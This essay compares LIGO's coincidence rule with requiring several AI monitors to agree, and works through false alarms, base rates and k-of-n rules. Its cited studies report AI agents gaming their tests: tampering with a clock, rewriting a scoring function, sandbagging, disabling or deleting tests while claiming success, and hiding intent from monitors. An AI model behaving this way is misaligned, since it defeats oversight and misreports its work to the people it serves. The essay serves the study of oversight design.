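# Requiring AI monitors to agree before an alarm: what LIGO's two-site coincidence test can teach

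## How LIGO's two-site test and AI monitors work

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) has two detectors about 3,000 km apart, one in Hanford, Washington, and one in Livingston, Louisiana. They measure gravitational waves, which are ripples in space that travel at the speed of light and come from events such as the merger of two black holes. The waves are so faint when they reach Earth that a lightning strike or an electronics fault can cause a blip of the same size in a detector. LIGO therefore normally applies a coincidence rule, counting an event as a possible signal only if both detectors register it at nearly the same moment, though it does accept some signals from a single detector.

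Companies that build or test AI also have a detection problem. AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks by running commands and writing code, leave behind far more records than people can read. These companies therefore use AI monitors, which are models, probes or rule-based programs that examine an AI system's behaviour and can flag it as harmful or suspicious. AI monitors also raise false alarms, and one possible remedy is to require two or more of them to agree before an alarm goes off. No published proposal applies LIGO's rule to AI monitors by name. Whether the rule would work for them depends on the details of how LIGO and the monitors operate.

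### What a LIGO detector measures

Each detector is an interferometer, an L-shaped instrument with two arms, each 4 km long. A half-reflecting mirror at the corner sends half of a laser beam down each arm. Mirrors at the far ends reflect the light back to the corner, where the two beams recombine, and a sensor measures the brightness of the combined light. If one arm becomes slightly longer than the other, the two light waves shift against each other and the brightness changes. This lets the instrument continuously track the difference in length between its arms.

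A passing gravitational wave stretches one arm while it squeezes the other, and then does the reverse. Physicists express the strength of the wave as a strain, h, which gives the change in relative length ΔL when multiplied by the arm length L:

ΔL = h × L

*Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger* (Abbott 2016), by the LIGO and Virgo collaborations, gives a peak strain of 1.0 × 10⁻²¹ for the first gravitational wave ever detected. That strain changes the length of a 4 km arm by 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, a few hundred times less than the width of a proton.

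LIGO is so sensitive that it responds to nearly everything. Its engineers hang the end mirrors from four-stage pendulums on actively steadied platforms, which cut ground motion above 10 Hz by more than ten orders of magnitude. Some of the remaining noise is steady, such as that from photons arriving at the sensor at random times. Steady noise is fairly easy to deal with because large excursions are rare and occur at a predictable rate.

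Glitches, which are short bursts of local noise, are harder to deal with. Large ones occur much more often than the statistics of steady noise would suggest. LIGO's *How do we know GW150914 was real?*, a plain-language account of the first detection, gives some everyday causes: someone bumps the table that holds the laser, nearby lightning creates a magnetic field that leaks into the wiring, or a piece of hardware fails.

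The two sites have the same equipment but different surroundings. Ocean waves in the Gulf of Mexico and the Atlantic shake the ground at Livingston much more than at Hanford, while Hanford has many more days of strong, gusty wind. More than 200,000 auxiliary measurements track the detectors and their environment, from vibrations in the air to the power of the laser. Staff also deliberately create loud sounds, shaking and magnetic fields to learn how each affects the data. When the auxiliary measurements show that a stretch of data is contaminated, analysts remove it. For the period around the first detection, they removed 4% of Hanford's data and 1% of Livingston's. Glitches that leave no clear trace in the auxiliary measurements stay in the data.

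### How matched filtering produces triggers

General relativity predicts that the gravitational wave from two merging black holes rises in frequency and strength as they spiral together, then dies away quickly. Matched filtering searches the data for this pattern. A computer slides a predicted waveform, or template, along the data and calculates at each moment how well the two match.

The search needs many templates because nobody knows in advance how heavy the objects will be or how fast they will spin. *GW150914* (Abbott, 2016), the collaborations' paper on this search, describes a bank of about 250,000. They cover pairs of objects with individual masses from 1 to 99 times the Sun's and a total mass of no more than 100 times the Sun's. The templates are close enough together that a signal falling between two of them loses at most about 3% of its measured strength.

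The output is a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) for each template at each moment t:

SNR²(t) = |⟨s|h⟩(t)|² / ⟨h|h⟩

Here s is the detector's data and h is the template. The angle brackets denote a frequency-by-frequency comparison of two signals, with the contribution at each frequency divided by the usual noise power there, so that the noisiest frequencies count least. In steady noise with no signal, SNR² averages 2. PyCBC, one of two analysis programs that LIGO ran separately on the same data, ignores anything with an SNR below 5.5, or an SNR² of about 30. Each peak above that threshold is a trigger.

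A loud enough glitch can produce a trigger even if it looks little like a merger. As a second check, PyCBC therefore divides the data into several frequency bands and tests whether the power in each band agrees with the template. A poor fit lowers the trigger's score. For the loudest bursts, PyCBC blanks out half a second of data around each one, which it did 450 times in this search. Noise still causes some triggers at each site, and the coincidence test has to deal with those.

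### The coincidence test on GW150914

Light takes 10 milliseconds to cover the distance between Hanford and Livingston, and gravitational waves travel at the same speed, so a real wave must reach the two sites no more than 10 ms apart. The gap depends on the wave's direction, ranging from zero for a wave travelling perpendicular to the line between the sites to the full 10 ms for one travelling along it.

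The search looks for pairs of triggers, one from each site, that come from the same template and fall within 15 ms of each other. That window includes 5 ms for uncertainty in the arrival time of weak signals. Requiring the same template makes the test much stricter, because two unrelated glitches would have to occur almost together and also resemble a signal from the same pair of black holes.

On 14 September 2015, at 09:50:45 UTC, both detectors registered an event, later named GW150914 after its date. A search for generic bursts, which does not use merger templates, reported it within three minutes, and the matched-filter search then found it too. The wave reached Hanford about 7 ms after Livingston, within the 10 ms limit. At both sites its frequency rose from 35 Hz to a peak of 250 Hz, with most of the rise taking place within a fifth of a second. The best explanation was a merger of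 two black holes of about 36 and 29 solar masses.

The combined SNR of the two detectors was 24. Abbott reports that noise alone would produce an event ranked at least this high less than once in 203,000 years. Analysts obtained this false alarm rate by shifting one site's data in time relative to the other's.

A pair of triggers has to pass the coincidence test to become a candidate, but to count as a confident detection it also has to be strong enough that accidental pairs are unlikely to explain it. On 12 October 2015 the search found a second pair that passed the coincidence test, with a combined SNR of 9.6. Investigators found no instrumental cause. But noise would produce an event that strong about once every 2.3 years, so LIGO did not claim it as a confident detection.

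### What AI monitors read and what they return

The first reason to use AI monitors is that there is too much material for people to check. OpenAI, for example, considers it impractical, if not impossible, for a person to review 10,000 or more lines of complex code by hand. Government evaluators have the same difficulty. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes AI tools that help the center's staff find cases where a model cheated on a test.

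Many monitors read transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent wrote, did and got back from its tools. In a simple version, METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, cut each transcript into chunks, repeated the first five messages in every chunk to keep the task clear, and prompted a language model for a suspicion score from 0 to 10 with a reason. Other monitors read a whole transcript at once, or have several models read parts and report to a higher-level model. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), which reviews the field, Kale and colleagues found that how the monitor is arranged matters more than how much information it gets, and that with a good arrangement a weaker model could monitor a stronger agent.

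A transcript may also include the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. METR tested monitors on two kinds of misbehaviour: reward hacking, where an agent cheats to get a high score, and sandbagging, where it underperforms on purpose. Hiding the reasoning from the monitors made little difference for reward hacking, which tends to be visible in the code, but it clearly hurt detection of sandbagging, which may leave no other trace. However, the same review cites work by Baker and colleagues in which training an agent against a monitor of its reasoning taught the agent to hide its intent.

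Some monitors focus on an agent's actions. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) proposes a system in which fixed rules check what the agent is about to do. If a rule fires, a language model examines the agent's recent records before the action can go ahead. Guard models are narrower and typically sort a single piece of text into categories of harm. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the target model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer) instead of text.

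A monitor may return a score, a category or a verdict with an explanation. The guard model Qwen3Guard returns "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". The action-auditing system returns "benign", "suspicious" or "malicious" and cites the records behind its verdict. When a monitor returns a score, someone has to choose how high it must be to raise a flag, much as LIGO's analysts chose an SNR threshold of 5.5.

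After a flag, the action-auditing system automatically blocks the pending action, shuts the agent down and files an incident report. At METR, researchers read the flagged transcripts themselves. A false alarm stops legitimate work in the automatic system, while at METR it takes up a researcher's time.

### False alarms, misses and base rates

For any such detector, a false alarm is a flag on a benign case, and a miss is a harmful case that gets no flag. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, so a detector with an 87% detection rate misses 13% of harmful cases. The base rate is the share of all examined cases that are harmful.

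LIGO and AI researchers count false alarms in different units. LIGO watches a continuous stream of data, so its false alarm rate is a number of events per year. AI monitors examine separate cases, and their false alarm rate is the share of benign cases that they flag. (Papers on AI usually call this the false positive rate.)

METR estimated that its staff could cope with a false alarm rate of about 5% during a typical evaluation. At that setting its best monitors had a detection rate of 87% for reward hacking and 78% for sandbagging. These sound like good figures, but what they mean for a reviewer depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose a monitor with the reward-hacking figures reads 10,000 transcripts, of which 1% are really harmful:

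| | Really harmful | Really benign |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 100 | 9,900 |
| Flags | 87 | 495 |
| No flag | 13 | 9,405 |

Only about one flagged transcript in seven is harmful. If the base rate is 0.1% instead, the monitor catches about nine harmful transcripts and raises about 500 false alarms, so a reviewer reads more than 50 flagged transcripts for each harmful one. The monitor is no worse than before, but harmful transcripts are rarer and it still flags benign ones at the same rate.

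A higher threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. METR also found that most of its monitors rarely gave intermediate scores, which leaves little room for adjusting a threshold. Some misses were not borderline cases. In one run, METR asked an agent to make a program faster, and the agent altered the clock so that the scoring script would measure a thousandth of the real time. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

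### Hall and Thompson's study of AI auditors

The most direct recent evidence on this trade-off comes from Hall and Thompson's *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, published in October 2026. They started from METR's investigation of a hack that a swarm of AI agents had carried out earlier that year, known as the Hugging Face incident after the company that hosts AI models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). METR had to use AI for much of the reading, which cost roughly $400,000. Among other weaknesses of this approach, its investigators warned that the model they used "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reviewing.

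To test how far such auditors can be trusted, Hall and Thompson reused MALT, a collection of agent transcripts that METR had built for its own tests a year earlier. MALT holds 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. People had reviewed 2,690 of them by hand and found 1,014 benign and 1,676 with some behaviour of concern. Hall and Thompson reran METR's tests with two of the models METR had used, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They kept the prompt close to METR's so the results would be comparable. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused the task. The study also added a second dataset of risky actions that agents had taken for users outside any test.

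At a 5% false alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. In one of the clear cases, OpenAI's o3 had to build a system that solves a programming problem in Rust. It noticed that it shared a software library with the grader and rewrote the scoring function so that every submission would pass. Every auditor agreed with the human reviewers that this was reward hacking, but the auditors missed trickier cases.

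The result for reward hacking is better than METR's 87%, but the 80% for sandbagging is barely above the earlier 78%. Neither number is a very reliable forecast. METR had only 103 natural examples of reward hacking and describes its estimates as noisy. Most of the sandbagging examples were staged. METR instructed a model to sabotage its work, then had another model remove mentions of that instruction from the reasoning. METR says that these examples are often obvious and that real sandbagging could be much subtler, so the 80% may well overstate how much real sandbagging the auditors would catch.

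Hall and Thompson's main conclusion is that the harder they pushed the auditors to catch every real problem, the more false alarms there were to sift through. They judge the models unsuitable for settings where nearly every instance of bad behaviour must be caught, but extremely useful for estimating how common it is. That makes sense because an analyst who knows a monitor's error rates can use them to correct the overall estimate, but not to tell which flagged transcripts contain real problems.

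MALT also cannot be used to estimate how many false alarms to expect in practice. More than 60% of its hand-reviewed transcripts contain behaviour of concern, because METR searched for such transcripts and produced others itself. METR warns against treating that share as a base rate. If the true rate in everyday use is far lower, a 5% false alarm rate would produce more false alarms than real cases, much as in the example of 10,000 transcripts. Requiring a second monitor to agree looks attractive in that situation.

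### The comparison, part by part

To carry LIGO's rule over to AI monitoring, each part of the two-site test needs a counterpart:

| LIGO | AI monitoring |
|---|---|
| A site, with its own detector | One AI monitor |
| A trigger: an SNR peak above 5.5 | A flag: a score above the threshold, or a suspicious verdict |
| A glitch | A benign oddity: harmless behaviour that looks suspicious |
| A gravitational-wave signal | Real misbehaviour |
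| Two triggers within 15 ms, from the same template | Two flags on the same piece of behaviour |
| A candidate event | An alarm |

Odd but benign behavior is fairly common in agent transcripts. For example, an agent that gives up on a task with half its budget unused may be sandbagging, or it may be stuck. METR notes that models can act in ways that fit its labels for benign reasons.

It is harder to tell whether two monitors have flagged the same behaviour by an AI agent than whether two detectors have picked up the same wave. LIGO requires the signals at its two sites to arrive within a time window set by the speed of light and to match the same template. A loose equivalent for AI monitors would require both to flag the same transcript, even if one flagged a deleted file and the other a remark in the agent's reasoning. A stricter rule, closer to LIGO's shared template, would require both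 to flag the same action as the same kind of misbehaviour.

The word "site" also covers both an instrument and its location, which at Hanford has its own ground, wind and wiring. An AI monitor corresponds to the instrument. The location corresponds more closely to the evidence source, which is the record a monitor reads, such as the agent's transcript or a system log. Two monitors can share one evidence source or each have their own.

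## What agreement between two detectors is worth

Unrelated glitches at Hanford and Livingston will occasionally fall within 15 ms of each other by chance. The coincidence rule's usefulness depends on how often this happens, which is fairly easy to calculate. A similar calculation works for two AI monitors that read the same transcripts.

### How often two detectors agree by accident

Suppose one site produces triggers at a rate R₁ and the other at a rate R₂, and nothing connects the two. Pick any trigger at the first site. It has an accidental partner if the second site happens to produce a trigger within a time τ before or after it, which is a stretch of 2τ in all. When triggers are rare, the chance of this is about 2τR₂. (For triggers that arrive at random at a constant average rate, the exact figure is 1 − e^(−2τR₂).) The first site produces R₁ triggers per second, each with this chance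 of a partner, so the rate of accidental coincidences is:

R_accidental = 2τR₁R₂

Ashton, Talbot and colleagues (2026) derive the formula this way in *Measuring the rate of glitches in interferometric gravitational wave detectors*. Suppose each site has one trigger every 100 seconds and τ is 15 ms. The rate of accidental coincidences is then 2 × 0.015 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 3 × 10⁻⁶ per second, or about one every four days. Each site produces 864 triggers a day, so only about one trigger in 3,300 coincides by chance with one at the other site.

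Because the two glitch rates multiply, cutting both by a factor of ten makes accidental pairs a hundred times rarer. Ashton and colleagues consider one glitch per 1,000 seconds reasonably typical of LIGO at its best. If both sites have that rate and glitches count as a pair when they fall within τ = 10 ms of each other, accidental pairs occur on average once every 580 days.

Accidental agreement is much more likely when the detectors are noisy. On 30 June 2023, one of LIGO's search programs picked up what looked like a black-hole merger. LIGO later retracted it because scattered light had added excess power to the data at both sites. Ashton and colleagues estimated the glitch rates in the surrounding hour and put the chance of at least one accidental pair in that hour at about 30%, compared with less than 0.01% at a rate of one glitch per 1,000 seconds. They had to fix some of their assumptions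 by hand to get a sensible answer, and they present the case more as a demonstration of their method than as a judgment about the event.

The formula assumes that the two sites' triggers are independent and that each site's rate is constant. *A Coincidence Null-Test for Poisson-Distributed Events* (Essick, Mo and Katsavounidis, 2020) makes the same assumptions and notes that both fail in many practical applications, though they are usually good approximations locally. Ashton and colleagues found that the glitch rate at Livingston rose by up to a factor of three at the start and end of the working day. If both sites had a threefold rise at once, accidental coincidences would be nine times as common, so a long-run average rate can be misleading.

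### Flags on a million transcripts

With AI monitors, the transcript takes the place of the time window. If two monitors are independent and one wrongly flags a benign transcript, the chance that the second flags it too is just the second monitor's false alarm rate. They are independent if, once we know whether a transcript is benign or harmful, knowing one monitor's verdict doesn't help predict the other's. Across all transcripts the verdicts will still tend to agree, since both monitors respond to real misbehaviour.

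If two monitors are independent and both must agree to raise an alarm, the pair's false alarm rate is the product of their individual false alarm rates, and its detection rate is the product of their individual detection rates. *Detecting gravitational waves from inspiraling binaries with a network* (2009) uses the same product for the detection rate of two gravitational-wave detectors with unrelated noise.

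Suppose a company has a million transcripts, 100 of them harmful, and each monitor flags 1% of benign transcripts and 80% of harmful ones. One monitor alone raises 9,999 false alarms and catches 80 harmful transcripts. If two independent monitors must agree, they raise about 100 false alarms (0.01 × 0.01 × 999,900) and catch 64 harmful transcripts (0.8 × 0.8 × 100). Someone reviewing the alarms would read about 164 transcripts instead of 10,079, but would miss 16 more harmful ones.

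The company could also raise an alarm when either monitor flags a transcript. This would catch 96 of the 100 harmful transcripts, because only 4% escape both monitors, but it would also produce about 19,900 false alarms.

Requiring agreement removes 99% of the false alarms here, since each has a 1 in 100 chance of an accidental partner. In the LIGO example, that chance was much smaller, about 1 in 3,300 from timing alone, before any comparison of templates. Two flags anywhere in the same long transcript are much weaker evidence of a shared cause than two triggers within 15 ms.

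Because requiring agreement reduces false alarms, a company could make each monitor more sensitive and still have fewer false alarms overall. Physicists do this when they combine very different instruments. *Coincidences between Gravitational Wave Interferometers and High Energy Neutrino Telescopes* (2008) considers pairing the Virgo gravitational-wave detector in Italy with ANTARES, an undersea neutrino telescope. It allows one accidental coincidence a year with a total window of one second. If the two instruments had equal trigger rates, each could produce about 15 false triggers a day without the pair exceeding that limit.

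The equivalent for the AI monitors would be to lower both thresholds until each flags 10% of benign transcripts. Both would then flag the same 1% of them, which matches the original single monitor's rate. To beat that monitor's 80% detection rate for harmful transcripts, each monitor would need to catch more than about 89% at its lower threshold, since 0.89 × 0.89 is roughly 0.8. That may be hard to arrange, because METR found that most of its monitors rarely gave intermediate scores.

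### Rules for three or more monitors

Requiring both of two monitors to flag a transcript is one case of a k-of-n rule, which raises an alarm when at least k of n monitors agree. If the monitors are independent and each flags a given kind of transcript with probability p, the chance of an alarm is:

P(at least k of n) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j monitors out of n. Setting p to 0.01 gives the rule's false alarm rate, and setting it to 0.8 gives its detection rate. For the same million transcripts, the results are:

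| Rule | False alarms | Harmful transcripts caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 9,999 | 80 | 0.8% |
| Either of two | 19,900 | 96 | 0.5% |
| Both of two | 100 | 64 | 39% |
| Any of three | 29,700 | 99 | 0.3% |
| Two of three | 300 | 90 | 23% |
| All three | 1 | 51 | 98% |

The two-of-three rule raises far fewer false alarms than a single monitor and catches ten more harmful transcripts. It catches more because one monitor's miss no longer matters if the other two catch the case. This works whenever each monitor catches more than half of the harmful cases, but it requires the monitors' misses, as well as their false alarms, to be independent.

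Gravitational-wave searches have used both strict and lenient versions of the agreement requirement. In *Upper limits from the LIGO and TAMA detectors*, a joint search with a Japanese detector, a candidate had to appear in every detector operating at the time. *Extending the PyCBC search for gravitational waves from compact binary mergers* (Davies, Dent and colleagues, 2020) instead accepts agreement between any two or more of three detectors, the two LIGO sites and Virgo. At the same false alarm rate, this search found 23% more simulated signals than the older two-detector search in idealised noise, and up to 40% more in real data.

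Some of that improvement comes from times when one detector is switched off, has poor data or is badly placed to detect the source. AI monitors can be unavailable too, as when two of the models Hall and Thompson tried refused the task. With a two-of-three rule, two monitors could still raise an alarm if the third were unavailable.

Agreement among all three detectors is much stronger evidence than agreement between two. *Results of the IGEC-2 search for gravitational wave bursts during 2005* (2007), which covers an earlier network of detectors, calculates how often three would agree by accident. It takes the trigger rate in one detector and multiplies it by the chance of a matching trigger in each of the other two, then by the chance that those two triggers are also close enough to each other. If all the windows are equal, the chance that the two are close enough is 3/4, and the accidental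 rate is 3τ²R₁R₂R₃. With one trigger per 100 seconds at each site and τ at 15 ms, all three would agree by accident about once in 47 years, compared with once in four days for a given pair.

Davies and colleagues therefore rank each candidate by how often real signals would produce something like it, relative to how often noise would, rather than only counting detectors. An AI monitoring system could do the same, giving more weight to a flag from a monitor that rarely raises false alarms.

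### How the base rate changes the result

The million transcripts had a base rate of 0.01%. In general, if the base rate is B and a rule has detection rate D and false alarm rate F, the share of its alarms that are real is:

B × D / (B × D + (1 − B) × F)

LIGO makes a similar correction. The methods paper for its current catalogue, *GWTC-5.0* (2026), describes how analysts calculate the probability that a candidate is real. They divide the rate of real signals at the candidate's rank by the combined rate of real signals and noise events at that rank. Noise alone would produce a candidate ranked as high as the retracted one of June 2023 about once every two years. Since LIGO now detects a few real signals a week, that was rare enough for the search program to give the candidate an 88% probability. This was reasonable given the inputs, but the noise at that time was unusually bad.

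*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) provides some base rates for AI agents, drawn from 8,600 real coding sessions. Transluce, an AI research organisation, took the sessions from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and from its own work. A language model, Claude Opus 5, judged each session against a detailed rubric. One behaviour it looked for was monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens a check on its work without the user's permission, for example by disabling a failing test.

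In SWE-chat, the judge found monitor evasion in 14.7% of sessions and severe cases in 1.9%. The table shows how the same hypothetical monitors, with a 1% false alarm rate and an 80% detection rate, would perform at these two base rates and two lower ones.

| Base rate | Share of alarms real, one monitor | Share real, both of two | False alarms avoided per extra miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (the example above) | 0.8% | 39% | 619 |
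| 0.1% | 7% | 86% | 62 |
| 1.9% (severe monitor evasion) | 61% | 99% | 3.2 |
| 14.7% (all monitor evasion) | 93% | 99.9% | 0.4 |

When 0.01% of transcripts are harmful, requiring two monitors to agree spares reviewers 619 false alarms for each additional harmful transcript missed. When 1.9% are harmful, most of a single monitor's alarms are real, and requiring agreement avoids only about three false alarms per additional miss. If the target is any monitor evasion at all, requiring agreement removes more real cases than false alarms.

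These base rates do not carry over easily to other settings. One user accounted for 41 of the severe cases, almost half, possibly because that user's projects had explicit rules about code review that an agent could break. In Transluce's own 3,671 sessions, the judge found monitor evasion in 0.7%, and the rate of severe cases rounded to zero. This suggests that the judge was not wrongly flagging anywhere near 1% of sessions as severe, unless the SWE-chat sessions were much harder to judge. A company deciding whether to require agreement will need to estimate the base rate of the particular behaviour it cares about in its own traffic.

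### What LIGO counts as agreement

So far we have counted two monitors as agreeing if both flagged the same transcript, for any reason. LIGO's requirements for agreement are stricter, and its analysts adjust them carefully.

The time window should be as short as possible without excluding real signals, because a longer window lets in more accidental coincidences. The LIGO and TAMA search aimed for the shortest window that still kept every simulated signal the detectors had picked up. That length depends on how precisely analysts can measure arrival times. *Search of S3 LIGO data for gravitational wave signals* (2007) looked for spinning objects. Their signals' arrival times were harder to measure, so the search needed a window of 100 ms, while a search for non-spinning black holes in the same data used 25 ms. For the same trigger rates, a window four times as long lets in four times as many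 accidental coincidences.

LIGO also compares the sources that the triggers at its two sites imply. Older searches required the masses to be similar. Usman, Nitz and colleagues (2015), in *The PyCBC search for gravitational waves from compact binary coalescence*, instead required exactly the same template, which fixes both masses and spins, and found that this made the search more sensitive. According to *Analysis Framework for the Prompt Discovery of Compact Binary Mergers* (2016), this requirement can slightly reduce the measured strength of a real signal, because noise differs between the sites and the template that fits best at Hanford may not be the one that fits best at Livingston.

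Requiring two detectors to agree on both time and masses still lets through very loud false alarms. Babak, Biswas and colleagues (2012), in *Searching for gravitational waves from binary coalescence*, applied both requirements to a month of real LIGO data. The accidental pairs that remained included triggers with SNRs in the hundreds and even thousands, while simulated steady noise reached only about 7 or 8. Because a real signal has to stand out from the accidental pairs, a search that stopped at this point would have reached only a hundredth of the distance possible in ideal noise, and so a millionth of the volume.

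Checks on the shape of each trigger recovered most of the loss. Babak and colleagues compared each trigger with its template in 16 frequency bands, much as PyCBC does. A second test rejected triggers if the fit had been poor for too long in the preceding six seconds. With both tests in place and bad stretches of data removed, the distance at which the search found half of the simulated signals was only about 10% shorter than in ideal noise.

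PyCBC's formula for lowering the score of a poor fit uses a measure of the mismatch, x, which is near 1 for a real signal. For x above 1:

adjusted SNR = SNR / [(1 + x³) / 2]^(1/6)

A mismatch of 10 lowers a glitch's SNR from 20 to about 7, while a real signal's SNR stays close to 20.

These shape tests work on one detector at a time, so much of LIGO's success against glitches does not come from agreement. The same may be true of AI monitors. Transluce's rubric for monitor evasion has comparable steps. The judge must find a check on the agent's work, confirm that it applied, identify what the agent did to weaken it and look for the user's permission. An agent that skips a test because the user told it to may look suspicious at first, but the last step rules out evasion. If such steps cut each monitor's false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, two independent monitors would produce about one joint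 false alarm in the million transcripts instead of 100.

### Requiring the same action and the same offence

A stricter rule would require both AI monitors to flag the same action for the same offence. Transluce already has its judge quote the evidence and give its location in the transcript, so it would be fairly easy to check for a match automatically.

How much this helps depends on how often false flags match compared with correct ones. Suppose that in the example of a million transcripts, 10% of the pairs of false flags name the same action and offence, and 90% of the pairs of correct flags do. Joint false alarms then fall from 100 to 10 and harmful transcripts caught fall from 64 to 58, so the share of alarms that are real rises from 39% to 85%. But if 80% of the false pairs match, 80 false alarms remain and the share rises only to 42%, a small gain for missing six more harmful transcripts.

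When two monitors wrongly flag a transcript, both are likely to pick whichever action looks oddest. They will therefore probably pick the same action more often than the 2% expected if each chose at random among 50 actions. An unusual but harmless command could easily mislead both, and then the stricter rule of requiring them to flag the same action would not help.

In PyCBC, Usman and colleagues keep every trigger until after comparing the two sites, because keeping only the strongest template at each site would lose many quiet signals. Two monitors might similarly detect the same problem but rank different problems as the worst in the transcript. To catch these matches, each monitor could list everything it flags as suspicious, and the system could look for overlap. Longer lists are more likely to overlap by chance, though. If each monitor picked five of the 50 actions at random, the lists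 would share at least one action 42% of the time.

Two monitors can flag the same transcript for different reasons. If the transcript is benign, a rule that only checks whether both monitors flagged it raises a false alarm. The stricter rule avoids this because it also requires their reasons to match.

Zhang describes a harder case. An agent was updating a set of software tests and could not get one to work. It deleted that test, then told the user that it had converted the tests. A monitor looking for evasion could flag the deletion, and one looking for exaggerated claims of success could flag the final report. Both would be right, but they would have named different actions and offences, so the strict rule would raise no alarm.

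A reasonable compromise would be to count two flags as agreeing if they concern the same event, here the missing test. This is closer to the older LIGO searches, which accepted similar masses instead of identical templates. Someone would still have to decide how closely two actions must be linked to count as the same event, and a looser definition would allow more accidental matches.

### The argument for using the rule

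The case for carrying LIGO's rule over to AI monitoring can be put as an argument with four premises:

1. Chance agreement between monitors can be measured.
2. False flags arise independently in different monitors.
3. Real misbehaviour registers in every monitor.
4. The extra misses cost less than the false alarms avoided.

If all four are true, a company should require its monitors to agree. The four are not equally certain, and some can partly make up for others.

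The first premise matters because nobody should just multiply two false alarm rates and trust the answer. If a company can measure how often both monitors flag the same benign transcript, it needs that rate to be low, but it does not need the second premise to be exactly true. Independence is the reason to expect a low rate. If both monitors made exactly the same mistakes, the second would remove none of the 9,999 false alarms. Asking for a second opinion does not ensure independence. While refining its rubrics, Transluce had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue against each severe verdict and decide whether to overturn it. This is a sensible way to catch errors, but the second model had seen the first one's judgment.

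The third premise is close to true for LIGO because a gravitational wave passes through both sites and the detectors are nearly aligned. It is less true of detectors that point in different directions, and according to the 2009 study of detector networks, using the same threshold for both then rejects many real signals. For AI monitors, satisfying the second premise makes the third harder to satisfy. Monitors that work very differently are less likely to share mistakes, but they are also more likely to disagree about real misbehaviour, because one of them may be unable to detect it.

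A two-of-three rule makes the third premise easier to meet, since only two of the monitors have to detect the misbehaviour. In the example, it also makes the fourth premise unnecessary, because the rule catches more harmful transcripts than a single monitor does. However, it requires a third monitor and depends more heavily on the monitors being independent.

When two monitors must agree, whether the fourth premise holds depends mostly on the base rate. If 0.01% of transcripts are harmful, a single monitor is the better choice only if the company would accept more than 619 extra false alarms to catch one more harmful transcript. Transluce measured a rate of 1.9% for severe monitor evasion. At that rate, anyone willing to read four benign transcripts to catch one more severe case should not require agreement.

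## Measuring chance agreement and detection rates

The first premise is that a company can measure how often its monitors agree by chance. LIGO's analysts have to make the same kind of measurement for their detectors. The formula 2τR₁R₂ predicts how many accidental pairs to expect overall, but the case for a candidate depends on how often two unusually strong glitches happen to pair up, and nobody can model glitches well enough to predict that.

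Nothing shields a detector from gravitational waves, so LIGO and Virgo cannot record noise alone. *Data analysis challenges in transient gravitational-wave astronomy* (Chassande-Mottin, 2013) describes how analysts instead shift one detector's data in time, which keeps all the glitches but means that a real signal no longer appears in both detectors' data at the same time.

### How time slides work

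Each shift is called a time slide. For GW150914, PyCBC started with the list of triggers from each site and went through these steps:

1. Add 0.1 seconds to the time of every trigger at one site. A real wave's two triggers are at most about 15 ms apart, so after the shift they no longer count as a pair.
2. Run the ordinary coincidence test on the two lists. Any pair that passes must be accidental.
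3. Record the combined strength of each accidental pair, which is √(SNR₁² + SNR₂²), using the SNRs already adjusted for poor fit.
4. Go back to the original lists and repeat with a shift of 0.2 seconds, then 0.3, and so on.
5. Count the accidental pairs that are at least as strong as the real candidate, and divide by the total length of all the shifted data.

The 0.1-second step has to be long enough for each slide to produce a new set of accidental pairs. In the paper on this search, Abbott compares the step with the 10 ms travel time plus the time over which a template's output stays correlated with itself, about 1 ms. The analysts also tested this by comparing the numbers of strong accidental pairs in consecutive slides. In the units they used, the differences would have a variance of 2 if the counts were independent, and the measured variance was 1.996.

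### From 16 days to 203,000 years

If the detectors ran together for a time T and each step is δ, there are about T/δ possible slides, each of which yields another stretch of data of length T. The total is:

T_background = T² / δ

The search had 16 days of usable data, or about 1.38 million seconds. Dividing that by 0.1 seconds gives 13.8 million slides, and 13.8 million times 16 days is about 606,000 years. Abbott gives 608,000 years, presumably because 16 days is rounded.

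None of the accidental pairs in those 608,000 years was as strong as GW150914, so the slides could give only an upper limit on the rate of false alarms that strong, one in 608,000 years. The search had sorted its templates into three classes, because glitches match short templates more easily, and it compared each candidate only with accidental pairs from the same class. A false alarm could have come from any of the three, so the analysts tripled the limit to one in about 203,000 years.

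The same data give the probability that noise would produce such an event during the 16 days of the search. If n accidental pairs are at least as strong as the candidate, the probability within one class is:

P = 1 − exp[−T(1 + n) / T_background]

With n = 0 this is about 7 × 10⁻⁸, and tripling it gives 2 × 10⁻⁷. Adding 1 to n keeps the result above zero, because a finite amount of data cannot justify an answer of exactly zero.

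The separate search for generic bursts used fewer slides. *Observing gravitational-wave transient GW150914 with minimal assumptions* (2016) reports that about 1.6 million slides produced 67,400 years of background. It also reports no sign that the rate of accidental pairs depended on the size of the shift or on when the detectors recorded the data.

### Where time slides fall short

The 608,000 years contain only 16 days' worth of glitches, combined in millions of ways. A type of glitch that occurs once a year would probably be missing from those 16 days.

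Wąs, Bizouard and colleagues (2009), in *On the background estimation by time slides*, worked out how much this matters. When the number of slides is small, adding more makes the estimate more precise. Eventually the error levels off, because every slide reuses the same triggers. If the sites have n₁ and n₂ triggers, the error in the estimated rate of accidental pairs cannot fall below a fraction of about:

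√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

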